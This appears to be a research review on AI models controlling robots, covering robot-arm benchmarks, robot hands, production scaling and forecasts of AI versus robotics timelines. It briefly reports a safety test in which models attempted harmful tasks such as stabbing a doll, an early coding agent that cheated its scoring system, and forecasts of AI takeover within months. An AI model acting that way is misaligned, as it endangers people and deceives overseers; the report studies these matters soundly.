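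Between July and October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days, the highest speed rose 4.4-fold, and the lowest cost fell by a factor of 6.2. These trends cover only four months and a handful of record-setting models. The score also can't keep doubling for long, since 48% can double only once before it reaches the maximum. After that, the useful measures would be speed, cost and how often the robot fails.

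Better harnesses help on real arms too. Laurente-Ticong describes another Robocurve experiment, in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let it adjust the speed of movements and send several commands without waiting for a new reply each time. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, the median time fell to four minutes, and the average AI cost fell from $164 to $13. Four minutes is still slow for a job a person could do in a few seconds.

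Leet and colleagues cite another study, by Jia and colleagues, in which Astra could also write and run programs. It succeeded in at least 80% of attempts in seven of eight set-ups, which included assembling parts, throwing at a target and folding a towel. Each run took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Robocurve tested whether general models and a specialised one would refuse dangerous instructions while controlling the same robot arms, and the results also show how well they performed the tasks. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that the tasks included stabbing a baby doll and putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Astra refused on safety grounds in two of 100 trials and completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted. MolmoAct2, a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI, completed six of 71. These results show little about what a VLA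 could do after extra training on the task, which companies normally give it before use.

### A simulated humanoid

In late November, Artificial Analysis released a test in which AI models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten household and industrial tasks. The robot had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. Each model had five practice runs at a task and could save instructions for itself. Artificial Analysis then tested it in rooms with different layouts and lighting.

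According to Laurente-Ticong, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, including partial credit, and fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5. The original GPT-6 Astra, less than three months older, scored 46.1 on the same test. Comparing the two Astra models this way gives better evidence of progress than comparing results across different harnesses, although the practice runs mean the test partly measures how well a model learns from experience.

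The average combines strong results at moving around with much weaker results at using the hands. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and the new Astra also did well on a toy piano and an abacus. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack. Whenever a robot moved a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven of the models broke it at least once, although they had been told it was fragile.

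These failures occurred even though a separate controller kept the robot upright. A real humanoid would also have to cope with a wet towel's weight pulling it forward and with physical contact that simulations model poorly.

### A large planner with a small controller

The evidence since September supports part of Binder's argument. General models can now use much of their knowledge of objects, instructions and geometry to move a robot arm, and newer models do this better. So far, they succeed mostly at slow tasks with objects that stay still until the robot touches them.

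Roboticists disagree about whether this will change. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubted that Astra would take over all of robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Shi pointed out that a small onboard model would also keep working without a connection.

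The case for a separate controller is especially strong for walking robots. Even if general models became 100 times faster than those in Anthropic's July tests, they could issue only 20 to 40 commands a second, less than half of what balancing requires. A small controller can already balance a robot well, so there is little reason to use an enormous model.

Combining a general model with a robot-trained one can also work better for robot arms. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a study by the robot company Galbot, compared two ways of using Astra on ten RoboDojo tasks. The average score was 37.81 when Astra chose every movement and 62.60 when it supervised π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA. π0.5 alone would have scored 24.43 on the same mix of tasks, according to the study's calculation from published results. In the combined system, π0.5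 controlled 85.6% of the steps, and Astra supplied or corrected the rest.

The study had only five attempts per task, and π0.5 had received extra training on RoboDojo's tasks. Still, the result is very different from Anthropic's July result, in which every general model made a VLA less successful on familiar tasks. Astra may be better at judging when to intervene, but the two studies also used different VLAs and benchmarks.

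This arrangement still requires robot data to train the small controller. A general model might avoid some of that training by writing the controller as an ordinary program. In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent write a robot program, test it in simulation and revise it over many rounds. The finished program directed the robot's movements without calling a large model, which avoided the delay of waiting for a response. It still used smaller trained networks to recognise objects and find places to grasp them.

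On a set of pick-and-place tasks with rearranged objects or altered instructions, the program succeeded in 45.0% of attempts, against 12.83% for π0.5. But the coding agent had learned from practice in the simulated environment, whereas π0.5 had learned from demonstrations of the original tasks. The researchers had to isolate the agent from the scoring system because early versions cheated.

Balance is harder to program. Berman and colleagues gave general models four hours and a graphics processor to train their own walking controllers. The best models produced fairly good controllers for a robot dog, but none could make a humanoid stand up.

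## Robot bodies: hands, cost and the speed of production

Even a perfect controller would have to use existing robot bodies until factories built better ones. Jonathan Hurst, who works at the humanoid robot company Agility Robotics, argues in its *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware* that the friction, weight and springiness of a robot's joints limit what any software can do with it. Industrial arms already beat people at following a precise path, but people remain much better at crossing rough ground and at assembly work, where a hand has to give way slightly as the parts touch. Hurst doubts that AI alone can close that gap.

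### Can robot hands match human ones?

In July 2026, 1X showed new hands for its NEO humanoid. The company says they can pick coins out of a wallet, use a screwdriver and plug in a USB cable, and its founder said they equal or beat human hands in every way that matters, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. In December, the Hindustan Times wrote that the top robot hands match or surpass human dexterity. But in the same article Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, said robot hands are less sensitive than human hands, which can easily find a single grain of sand by touch.

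Much of this disagreement comes from how people use the word "dexterity". Some use it for the movements and grips a hand can make. Science News' *Move over, humanoids. Robotic body parts step up* describes a detached robot hand that "surpasses human dexterity" in this sense, because it crawls on its fingertips and grasps objects in ways human hands can't. In ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026), Rich Walker, a director of the hand maker Shadow Robot, says that movement alone is not dexterity. Walker would be more impressed by a robot that could reliably unscrew lids from bottles of different sizes and materials. It would have to find the right grip, feel whether the lid had moved, and recover when a bottle differed from the last one.

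Most of the following figures come from the makers, as reported in Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand*, Humanoid.Guide's *SharpaWave* and *NEO Gets New Hands*, and the repair company iFixit's list of NEO specifications. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Hand | Force | Touch sensing | Durability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average man's | Lifts about 20 kg | About 17,000 receptors | Decades, with healing | — |
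| Honda's | 50 newtons at a fingertip, for 150 seconds | 288 channels, plus a force sensor in each fingertip | 450,000 test cycles completed | — |
| Sharpa Wave | Over 20 newtons at a fingertip | Over 1,000 sensors per fingertip | — | $50,000 |
| 1X NEO | — | Pressure, location and slip | Tendon drive rated for 2 million cycles at normal load | Part of a $20,000 robot |

Fifty newtons is about the weight of five kilograms, which is a lot for one fingertip. Older research hands were weaker. Inference Magazine gives a whole-hand payload of nine kilograms for NASA's Robonaut 2 and four for Shadow's hand. We can't tell from the table how close Honda has come to human strength, because the force of a fingertip and the weight a whole hand can lift are different measurements.

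A robot hand's sense of touch depends on its gears and the material of its sensors, as well as the number of sensors. 1X's *NEO's Hands* explains that most robot hands use gears that reduce the motor's speed by a factor of 100 or 200 to gain force. Friction in these gears absorbs small forces from the fingertips before they reach the motor. 1X's gears reduce the speed by a factor of only about 5 to 15, so a push on the finger also moves the motor, which can measure the push. Zaki Hussein, whose company Touchlab makes an electronic skin for robot fingers, told ARIA that a sensor surface that is too rigid distorts the force it is meant to measure.

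Touchlab's skin helped a robot hold a piece of ice that became more slippery as it melted. Hussein thinks the experiment shows that a robot may not need very elaborate sensors to notice when an object starts to slip. This only partly answers Brooks's worry about touch, because a robot that can hold ice may still be unable to use touch for other tasks, such as finding a key in a pocket.

Robot hands plausibly match human hands in movement, but it has not been shown that they match them in any other respect. Honda's hand can thread a needle and cut with scissors, but those demonstrations don't show how often it succeeds or whether it could keep doing these tasks for a year.

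Good hands are also hard to make in quantity. A pair from Sharpa costs $100,000, five times the early-access price Market Business News gives for an entire NEO robot. ChinaTalk found that some right hands cost less than left ones because makers produce more of them, which suggests that small production runs explain part of the price. In October 2025, Tesla reportedly had a stock of Optimus bodies without hands or forearms, according to TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025). 1X says it can make 10,000 hands in 2026, enough for 5,000 robots.

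Many jobs don't require such hands. Hurst compares today's five-fingered robots to early flying machines with flapping wings, and expects later designs to look less like people.

### Batteries, wear and repair

Short battery life doesn't reduce a robot's working hours much, at least indoors. According to iFixit's list, NEO runs for four hours on a charge and needs six minutes of charging for each hour of use. It could therefore work almost 22 hours a day, stopping to charge for 24 minutes after every four hours. Heavy work would drain the battery faster, and a bigger battery would make the robot heavier, which uses more power. A robot at a remote mine would also need a charger nearby. Fixed arms avoid these problems because they plug into the mains.

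Wear is more serious. If a robot closed its hand every five seconds for 20 hours a day, it would do so 14,400 times a day. NEO's tendon drives are rated for two million cycles under normal load, which would last about 139 days at that pace. Under three times the normal load, the rating falls to 100,000 cycles, or about a week. Honda reports that its hand has completed 450,000 cycles, equivalent to about a month at the same pace, and it may last much longer. Household robots would grip things far less often.

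A robot can stay useful if its worn parts are replaced. 1X promises to replace a tendon drive within a day, and Hurst thinks designers should treat tendons like the soles of shoes, as parts to be replaced when they wear out. If each robot had ten parts that lasted 139 days, a fleet of a million would need about 72,000 replacements a day. Human mechanics would have to do this work until robots could repair one another.

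Other parts fail too. Wires break after repeated bending, and the robot maker Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, which would take just over three years at one bend every five seconds. Tesla stopped buying parts for Optimus in June 2025 while it revised the design. DIGITIMES (2025) reported that the robot's joint motors were overheating, its transmissions wore out too soon and its batteries did not last long enough. These are ordinary engineering problems, but some of them appear only after robots have run for months.

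### Falling prices

Righetti's laboratory paid about $1 million for a humanoid in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent Chinese machine now costs around $50,000. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. Some of that fall may come from customers choosing smaller models, so the price of a robot fit for factory work has probably fallen less.

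Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that each doubling of production lowers the cost by 20%, as happened with solar power. Todd starts from a price of $100,000, which is now too high for a typical humanoid. Starting from $25,000 instead, four doublings would bring the cost to about $10,000:

$25,000 × 0.8⁴ ≈ $10,200

If production doubled four times from 60,000 robots a year, it would reach just under a million a year. A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Todd adds a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which doubles the hourly cost, and about three cents an hour for electricity.

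At that price, the AI could cost far more than the body. In Robocurve's tests, Astra's premium service cost nearly $250 an hour, while the cheapest model, which was much slower, cost less than $6. These costs are falling quickly, and a small onboard model would avoid most of them. Buyers also have to pay people to supervise the robot and correct its mistakes.

### How many humanoids are doing useful work?

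The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The firm expects around 60,000 for the whole year and, according to Hindustan Times (2026), industry revenue of about $1.6 billion, or roughly $27,000 per robot.

Other counts differ. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put shipments for the half-year at more than 22,000 and forecast over 50,000 for the year. A Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 from China alone in the same six months, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The groups may disagree about what counts as a humanoid or a shipment.

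The two firms also disagree about how the robots are used. Smart Analytics Global says more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses. Counterpoint says more than 60% went to entertainment, data collection and research, with 19% for service and guiding visitors, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. Both could be right if Smart Analytics Global counts paid entertainment, such as a robot dancing at an event, as commercial use.

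By Counterpoint's figures, only about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots went to factories, warehouses and logistics companies. Many of those were not yet doing regular work. In December, a Counterpoint analyst said such uses were still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve or guide the public. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots at Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year.

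The world's five million conventional robots still do nearly all the industrial work that robots do, and factories install about ten new conventional robots for every humanoid that manufacturers ship.

### Chinese parts and the US import rule

Chinese makers built more than 97% of the humanoids in Smart Analytics Global's count. Many American companies depend on Chinese parts to build their own robots. Companies at the Conference on Robot Learning told ChinaTalk that suppliers elsewhere usually charged more for worse products and took longer to deliver them. Chinese suppliers also gain experience with every order, which makes it harder for others to catch up.

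The magnets in the motors are the weakest point in the supply chain. Powerful small motors use permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals, and Western factories can't produce enough of these magnets. An American company that designs its own motor can therefore still effectively need China's permission to build it in large numbers.

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from getting the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. The FCC (2026) cited the risks of depending on foreign suppliers and of someone spying through the robots or taking control of them remotely. The rule covers humanoids, robot dogs and other mobile ground robots from every foreign country. It doesn't ban models that the FCC had already authorised, and people can keep using robots they own.

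According to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the FCC's rule treats a robot as foreign-made unless a company manufactures it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of the total cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. The rule doesn't list components separately, so a laboratory can still import a Chinese hand, and it exempts fixed industrial robots. Companies can ask the Department of War for an exception, but only until 1 January 2028.

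A Unitree salesperson told ChinaTalk that the company had licences for all its current models, so the rule will matter more as those models become outdated. The rule protects American makers from cheap competitors but will also force them to replace many of their Chinese parts with more expensive ones. It will probably slow adoption in the United States but affect world output less, since China is both the main producer and the largest market.

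### How fast could output grow?

If output starts at *N*₀ robots a year and grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to reach *N* a year is

*t* = ln(*N*/*N*₀) ÷ ln *g*

Going from 60,000 to 100 million a year means growing about 1,667-fold. The time this takes depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Growth in annual output | Years to reach 100 million | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 28 | 2054 |
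| 70% a year | 14 | 2040 |
| Doubling every year | 10.7 | 2037 |
| Tripling every year | 6.8 | 2033 |

Todd considers annual growth of 30% a low estimate, because many large companies have grown that fast for long periods. A rate of 70% matches Smart Analytics Global's forecast of half a million shipments in 2030, and IDC (2026) forecasts almost the same number. Tripling every year would roughly continue this year's rate. The starting figure matters much less than the growth rate, since if the true number for 2026 were 120,000, yearly doubling would reach 100 million only one year sooner.

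Annual output also differs from the number of robots in use. If each robot lasted three years and output had been doubling every year, about 175 million robots would be in use when output reached 100 million a year.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, looked for the parts that would run out first. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, a type of precision reducer, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry gets any. Three doublings from 60,000 would bring output to 480,000, so at that pace robot makers would reach the limit in 2029 unless suppliers expanded.

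Suppliers will probably expand. Reducers must be made accurately to within micrometres, but this doesn't require the clean rooms of a chip factory, and Chinese companies are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière think that output of reducers could quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and grow 10- to 30-fold if demand for robots surged. Complex hands would increase the number needed, since Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand.

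With unlimited money, a company could build a factory in China in six to nine months, but would need two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. To make ten million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas factory, with some 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These requirements are small relative to the world economy.

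Denain and Rivière also studied earlier surges in demand. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry, even with wartime funding. For robots, they suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, while people still run the factories. They judge that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

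### Converting car factories

Todd's estimate is much higher. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing around 1,500 kilograms each, while a humanoid weighs about 80. If industry could turn half of that mass into robots, the result would be:

90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks industry might reach that number in under five years, though he invites people who know manufacturing to correct him. Commenters on the LessWrong copy, *How quickly could robots scale up*, objected that not every car plant would convert and that robots have more motors and joints than cars. Another commenter replied that making humanoids isn't that different from making cars, and that software has been the real obstacle.

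Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to assemble. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, compared with 0.1 cars. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. A billion humanoids would also need six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current production. Car factories could still supply a lot of space, staff and manufacturing skill, but most of the specialized parts would have to come from new plants.

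In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the whole US economy once AI and robots can do all human labour and everything people don't consume goes into growth. At $30,000 per robot, the economy would have about 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth, if all equipment ran day and night. Robots are a minor constraint in this model because energy takes longer to expand. This finding assumes that designers already know which robots to build.

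The model also lets the economy convert existing buildings and machines to new uses, but this saves a few months at most, because most of them are still needed to make things people use and houses are of little help in building factories. However, Binder measures the saving by how soon energy production grows, so converting car plants could do more for the early supply of robots than for the economy as a whole.

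### What could break the trend

The most immediate risk is that demand runs out. Theme parks and robotics laboratories can't absorb millions of humanoids a year, so yearly doubling will soon require customers who buy robots to do useful work. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, and industry insiders quoted in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) warned that mass production does not guarantee commercial success. If robots remain too slow and unreliable, many of these companies could fail.

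Companies' targets are a weak guide to actual production. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Tesla planned to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. Tesla had finished nearly 1,000 when it paused production in mid-2025. Smart Analytics Global counted fewer than 600 humanoids shipped by all makers outside China in the first half of 2026, although that count may leave out robots that companies kept for themselves.

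Politics could also interrupt growth. China could restrict magnet exports, and other countries could copy the American import rule. Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) notes that the US House of Representatives has also passed a provision aimed at the Pentagon's purchases of humanoids from foreign adversaries. Todd adds that a public backlash could keep robots out of many jobs.

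Even without such shocks, growth normally slows as an industry matures. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid output was doubling every six months between 2022 and 2025, but from a tiny base. Output of robot dogs, a somewhat older product, doubled every ten months. Output of robot arms, which factories have bought for decades, was on course to double only every eight years.

Growth could also speed up. A controller that removed the cost of programming robot arms for each new task would create demand that earlier trends don't reflect, though factories would still need a year or more to increase production. Robots could eventually help build other robots, but Denain and Rivière expect this to make a large difference only after human workers have built the first few waves.

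## Forecasts of the relative pace of AI and robotics

Forecasters can compare AI and robotics by how fast each improves, by when each reaches a given level of ability, or by how widely people use it, and each comparison gives a different gap. Robots could improve as fast as AI and still reach every milestone ten years later, because they started further behind. Widespread use of robots could come even later, because factories would have to build them.

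### Rates of improvement

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from Cotra's employer, METR. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR finds this length by fitting a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

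*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

METR (2026) calculated that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or more than tripled each year. Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models reached a horizon of 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

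METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A rough calculation shows what that could mean for robots. If robots can now handle jobs that take a person three minutes, roughly the length of the most impressive demonstrations, they are about nine doublings short of 27 hours:

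log₂(27 × 60 ÷ 3) ≈ 9.1

| Doubling time for robots | Years until robots reach 27 hours |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2.7 |
| 7 months | 5.3 |
| 1 year | 9.1 |
| 2 years | 18 |

These are the times robots would need to reach AI's current level, and AI will have advanced further by then. The starting point is also generous to robots, because a company's best demonstration is easier to achieve than succeeding half the time on a varied set of jobs.

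Robots, however, may not need such long horizons. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, folding towels all day is a task of a minute or two, and so is much factory work. Rebuilding an engine is a long task because each step depends on what the mechanic has already found. For repetitive work, reliability matters more than length, and a robot that fails half the time is useless. METR doesn't report horizons at 99% success, partly because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

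Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that describes itself as rough, compares how quickly AI and robot technology become more efficient. It estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and that AI chips double the computation they deliver per dollar about every two years. For robot technology, it suggests a doubling every one to four years. At these rates, algorithms would improve at least 16-fold and chips fourfold over four years, for a combined gain of at least 64-fold, while robots would improve between two- and 16-fold.

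The figure for robots is little more than a guess, and doubling efficiency doesn't necessarily produce new abilities. Forethought also published the note in May 2025, before general models could control robot arms usefully. Robocurve's tests on real arms suggest that robot software may now improve at the pace of general AI. Motors, gearboxes and artificial skin can't improve in the same way, so a single rate for "robotics" doesn't capture the widening gap between software and hardware.

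### Does the software trend exaggerate AI's lead?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that time horizons make AI look much more capable than it is in ordinary work. He compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and says that real research is messier than benchmark tasks and that the difference between the forecasts and actual performance is growing.

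OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These results suggest a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's own research, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Using three hours in the calculation above would put robots six doublings behind instead of nine. Robots also perform better in tests, such as Figure's trials of practised chores, than in ordinary use. A fair comparison would have to correct the figures for both AI and robots, but nobody knows how large those corrections should be.

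AI also remains weaker where answers are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress has clearly accelerated since the first reasoning models of 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. AGI requires judgement as well as programming, so it could arrive later than the software trend suggests, which would give robots more time to catch up.

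### Dates for AI and for robots

Cotra and Lee have both forecast when AI will become self-sufficient, which requires capable machines as well as capable AI. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote at the start of 2026 that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In a conversation with Cotra, Lee gave a median of 50 years. They disagree much less about AI itself. According to Cotra, Lee had written that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so nearly all the delay he expects is physical.

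Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Given his median of 50 years, the prototype would be roughly 30 to 40 years away. His estimate for the expansion is not especially slow, since even yearly doubling would take about 11 years to bring output to 100 million. The main disagreement is whether today's humanoids count as the start of that expansion. Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if production of a good enough body were doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs would then fall predictably, but said the robots would also have to be easy to repair.

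Cotra's forecast also covers more than robots. It includes the possibility that very intelligent AI would develop tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves, letting it bypass much of today's industry. Someone who agrees with her about robots but thinks this route is impossible should expect self-sufficient AI later than she does.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, publishes forecast dates only for cognitive milestones. One is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a date for this milestone. A later one is the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which AI systems working alone would be more valuable to a company than the best human research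 team without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives dates for this milestone and for AI that can automate all white-collar work.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
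| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Cotra, 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Lee, 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, 10–20% never |

Most of the methods behind the November forecasts put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasts extrapolate trends such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and the speed-up its staff report, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows development. None of these trends includes physical work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi considers the forecasts somewhat too early and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

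On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo said he expects companies to automate AI research first, while the rest of the economy stays much as it is. He expects this to lead to AI far more intelligent than people, which would learn new skills from as little data as a person needs and would quickly learn to operate existing robots. Manufacturing enough robots would take longer. In *AI 2027*, the scenario he published with colleagues in 2025, the transformation of industry takes about a year.

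Kokotajlo and his colleagues reached that figure by looking at how fast countries converted factories to war production in the Second World War and guessing that superintelligent managers could do it about five times faster. They reasoned that the best industrialists already build much faster than ordinary ones, so people are probably not close to building as fast as possible. Kokotajlo suggested that Elon Musk might be twice as fast as other leading industrialists, and that a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk.

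The argument that better management would speed up construction is weak. Building a robot factory five times faster than in Denain and Rivière's best case would mean finishing in five to eight weeks, including laying the foundations and getting the machine tools delivered. Musk's own record with humanoids is also mixed, since Tesla paused production of Optimus. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the factor of five is a guess and that the change could be faster or slower.

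Some forecasts put AI takeover before a large robot workforce could plausibly exist. Lifland said in November that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. According to thezvi, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months. Factories could not build millions of capable robots in that time, so these forecasts only make sense if AI could take control through computers and people's cooperation.

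### How quickly each spreads

The difference is especially large in commercial use. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, nine months after its release. That is well above the $1.6 billion forecast for the entire humanoid industry in 2026. Conventional industrial robots earn far more than humanoids, but their number is growing slowly. Forethought says the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

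Robots might multiply much faster once they could do the work in robot factories. Forethought makes two estimates of how long the number of robots would then take to double. One is based on American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half as much as its buildings and equipment. If all that output went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and good AI management might cut this to a year or less.

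The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average pace would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one to two years because new factories take time and money to build, then shortens it to about a year or less because AI would also remove the cost of human planning and design. Elsewhere in the note, it settles on "a few years, rather than months or decades".

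Both methods start from the point when AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. They estimate how long the gap might last after that, but not when AI will reach that point.

### The forecasting record

Published forecasts for robots, including Moravec's timetable and the South Korean minister's, have mostly been too early. Driverless cars also took longer than many people expected. In 2010, Lee and the journalist Ryan Avent made a bet about the future of autonomous vehicles. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that he won the bet, which came due in March 2026.

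Recent forecasts have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, although the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. Seven weeks after making her forecast, Cotra (2026) called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

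METR's November figure of 27 hours is very close to Cotra's original forecast and far below her revised one. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had switched to harder tasks and AI companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Still, forecasters can overreact to one striking result. In a review for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra found that her predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

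The AI Futures Project has also changed its dates in both directions. *AI 2027* described AGI arriving in 2027. When the group checked the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that events had moved about 65% as fast as predicted. At the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons had grown faster than he expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

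The biggest change came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive they had used in August, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

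The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment also covers only one company.

These revisions followed evidence about AI research, not Astra's results with robot arms. They make the expected date of AGI several years earlier but do not directly concern robots. Someone who shares Lee's view should therefore expect a longer gap than before, while Kokotajlo would expect earlier AI to lead to earlier robots as well.

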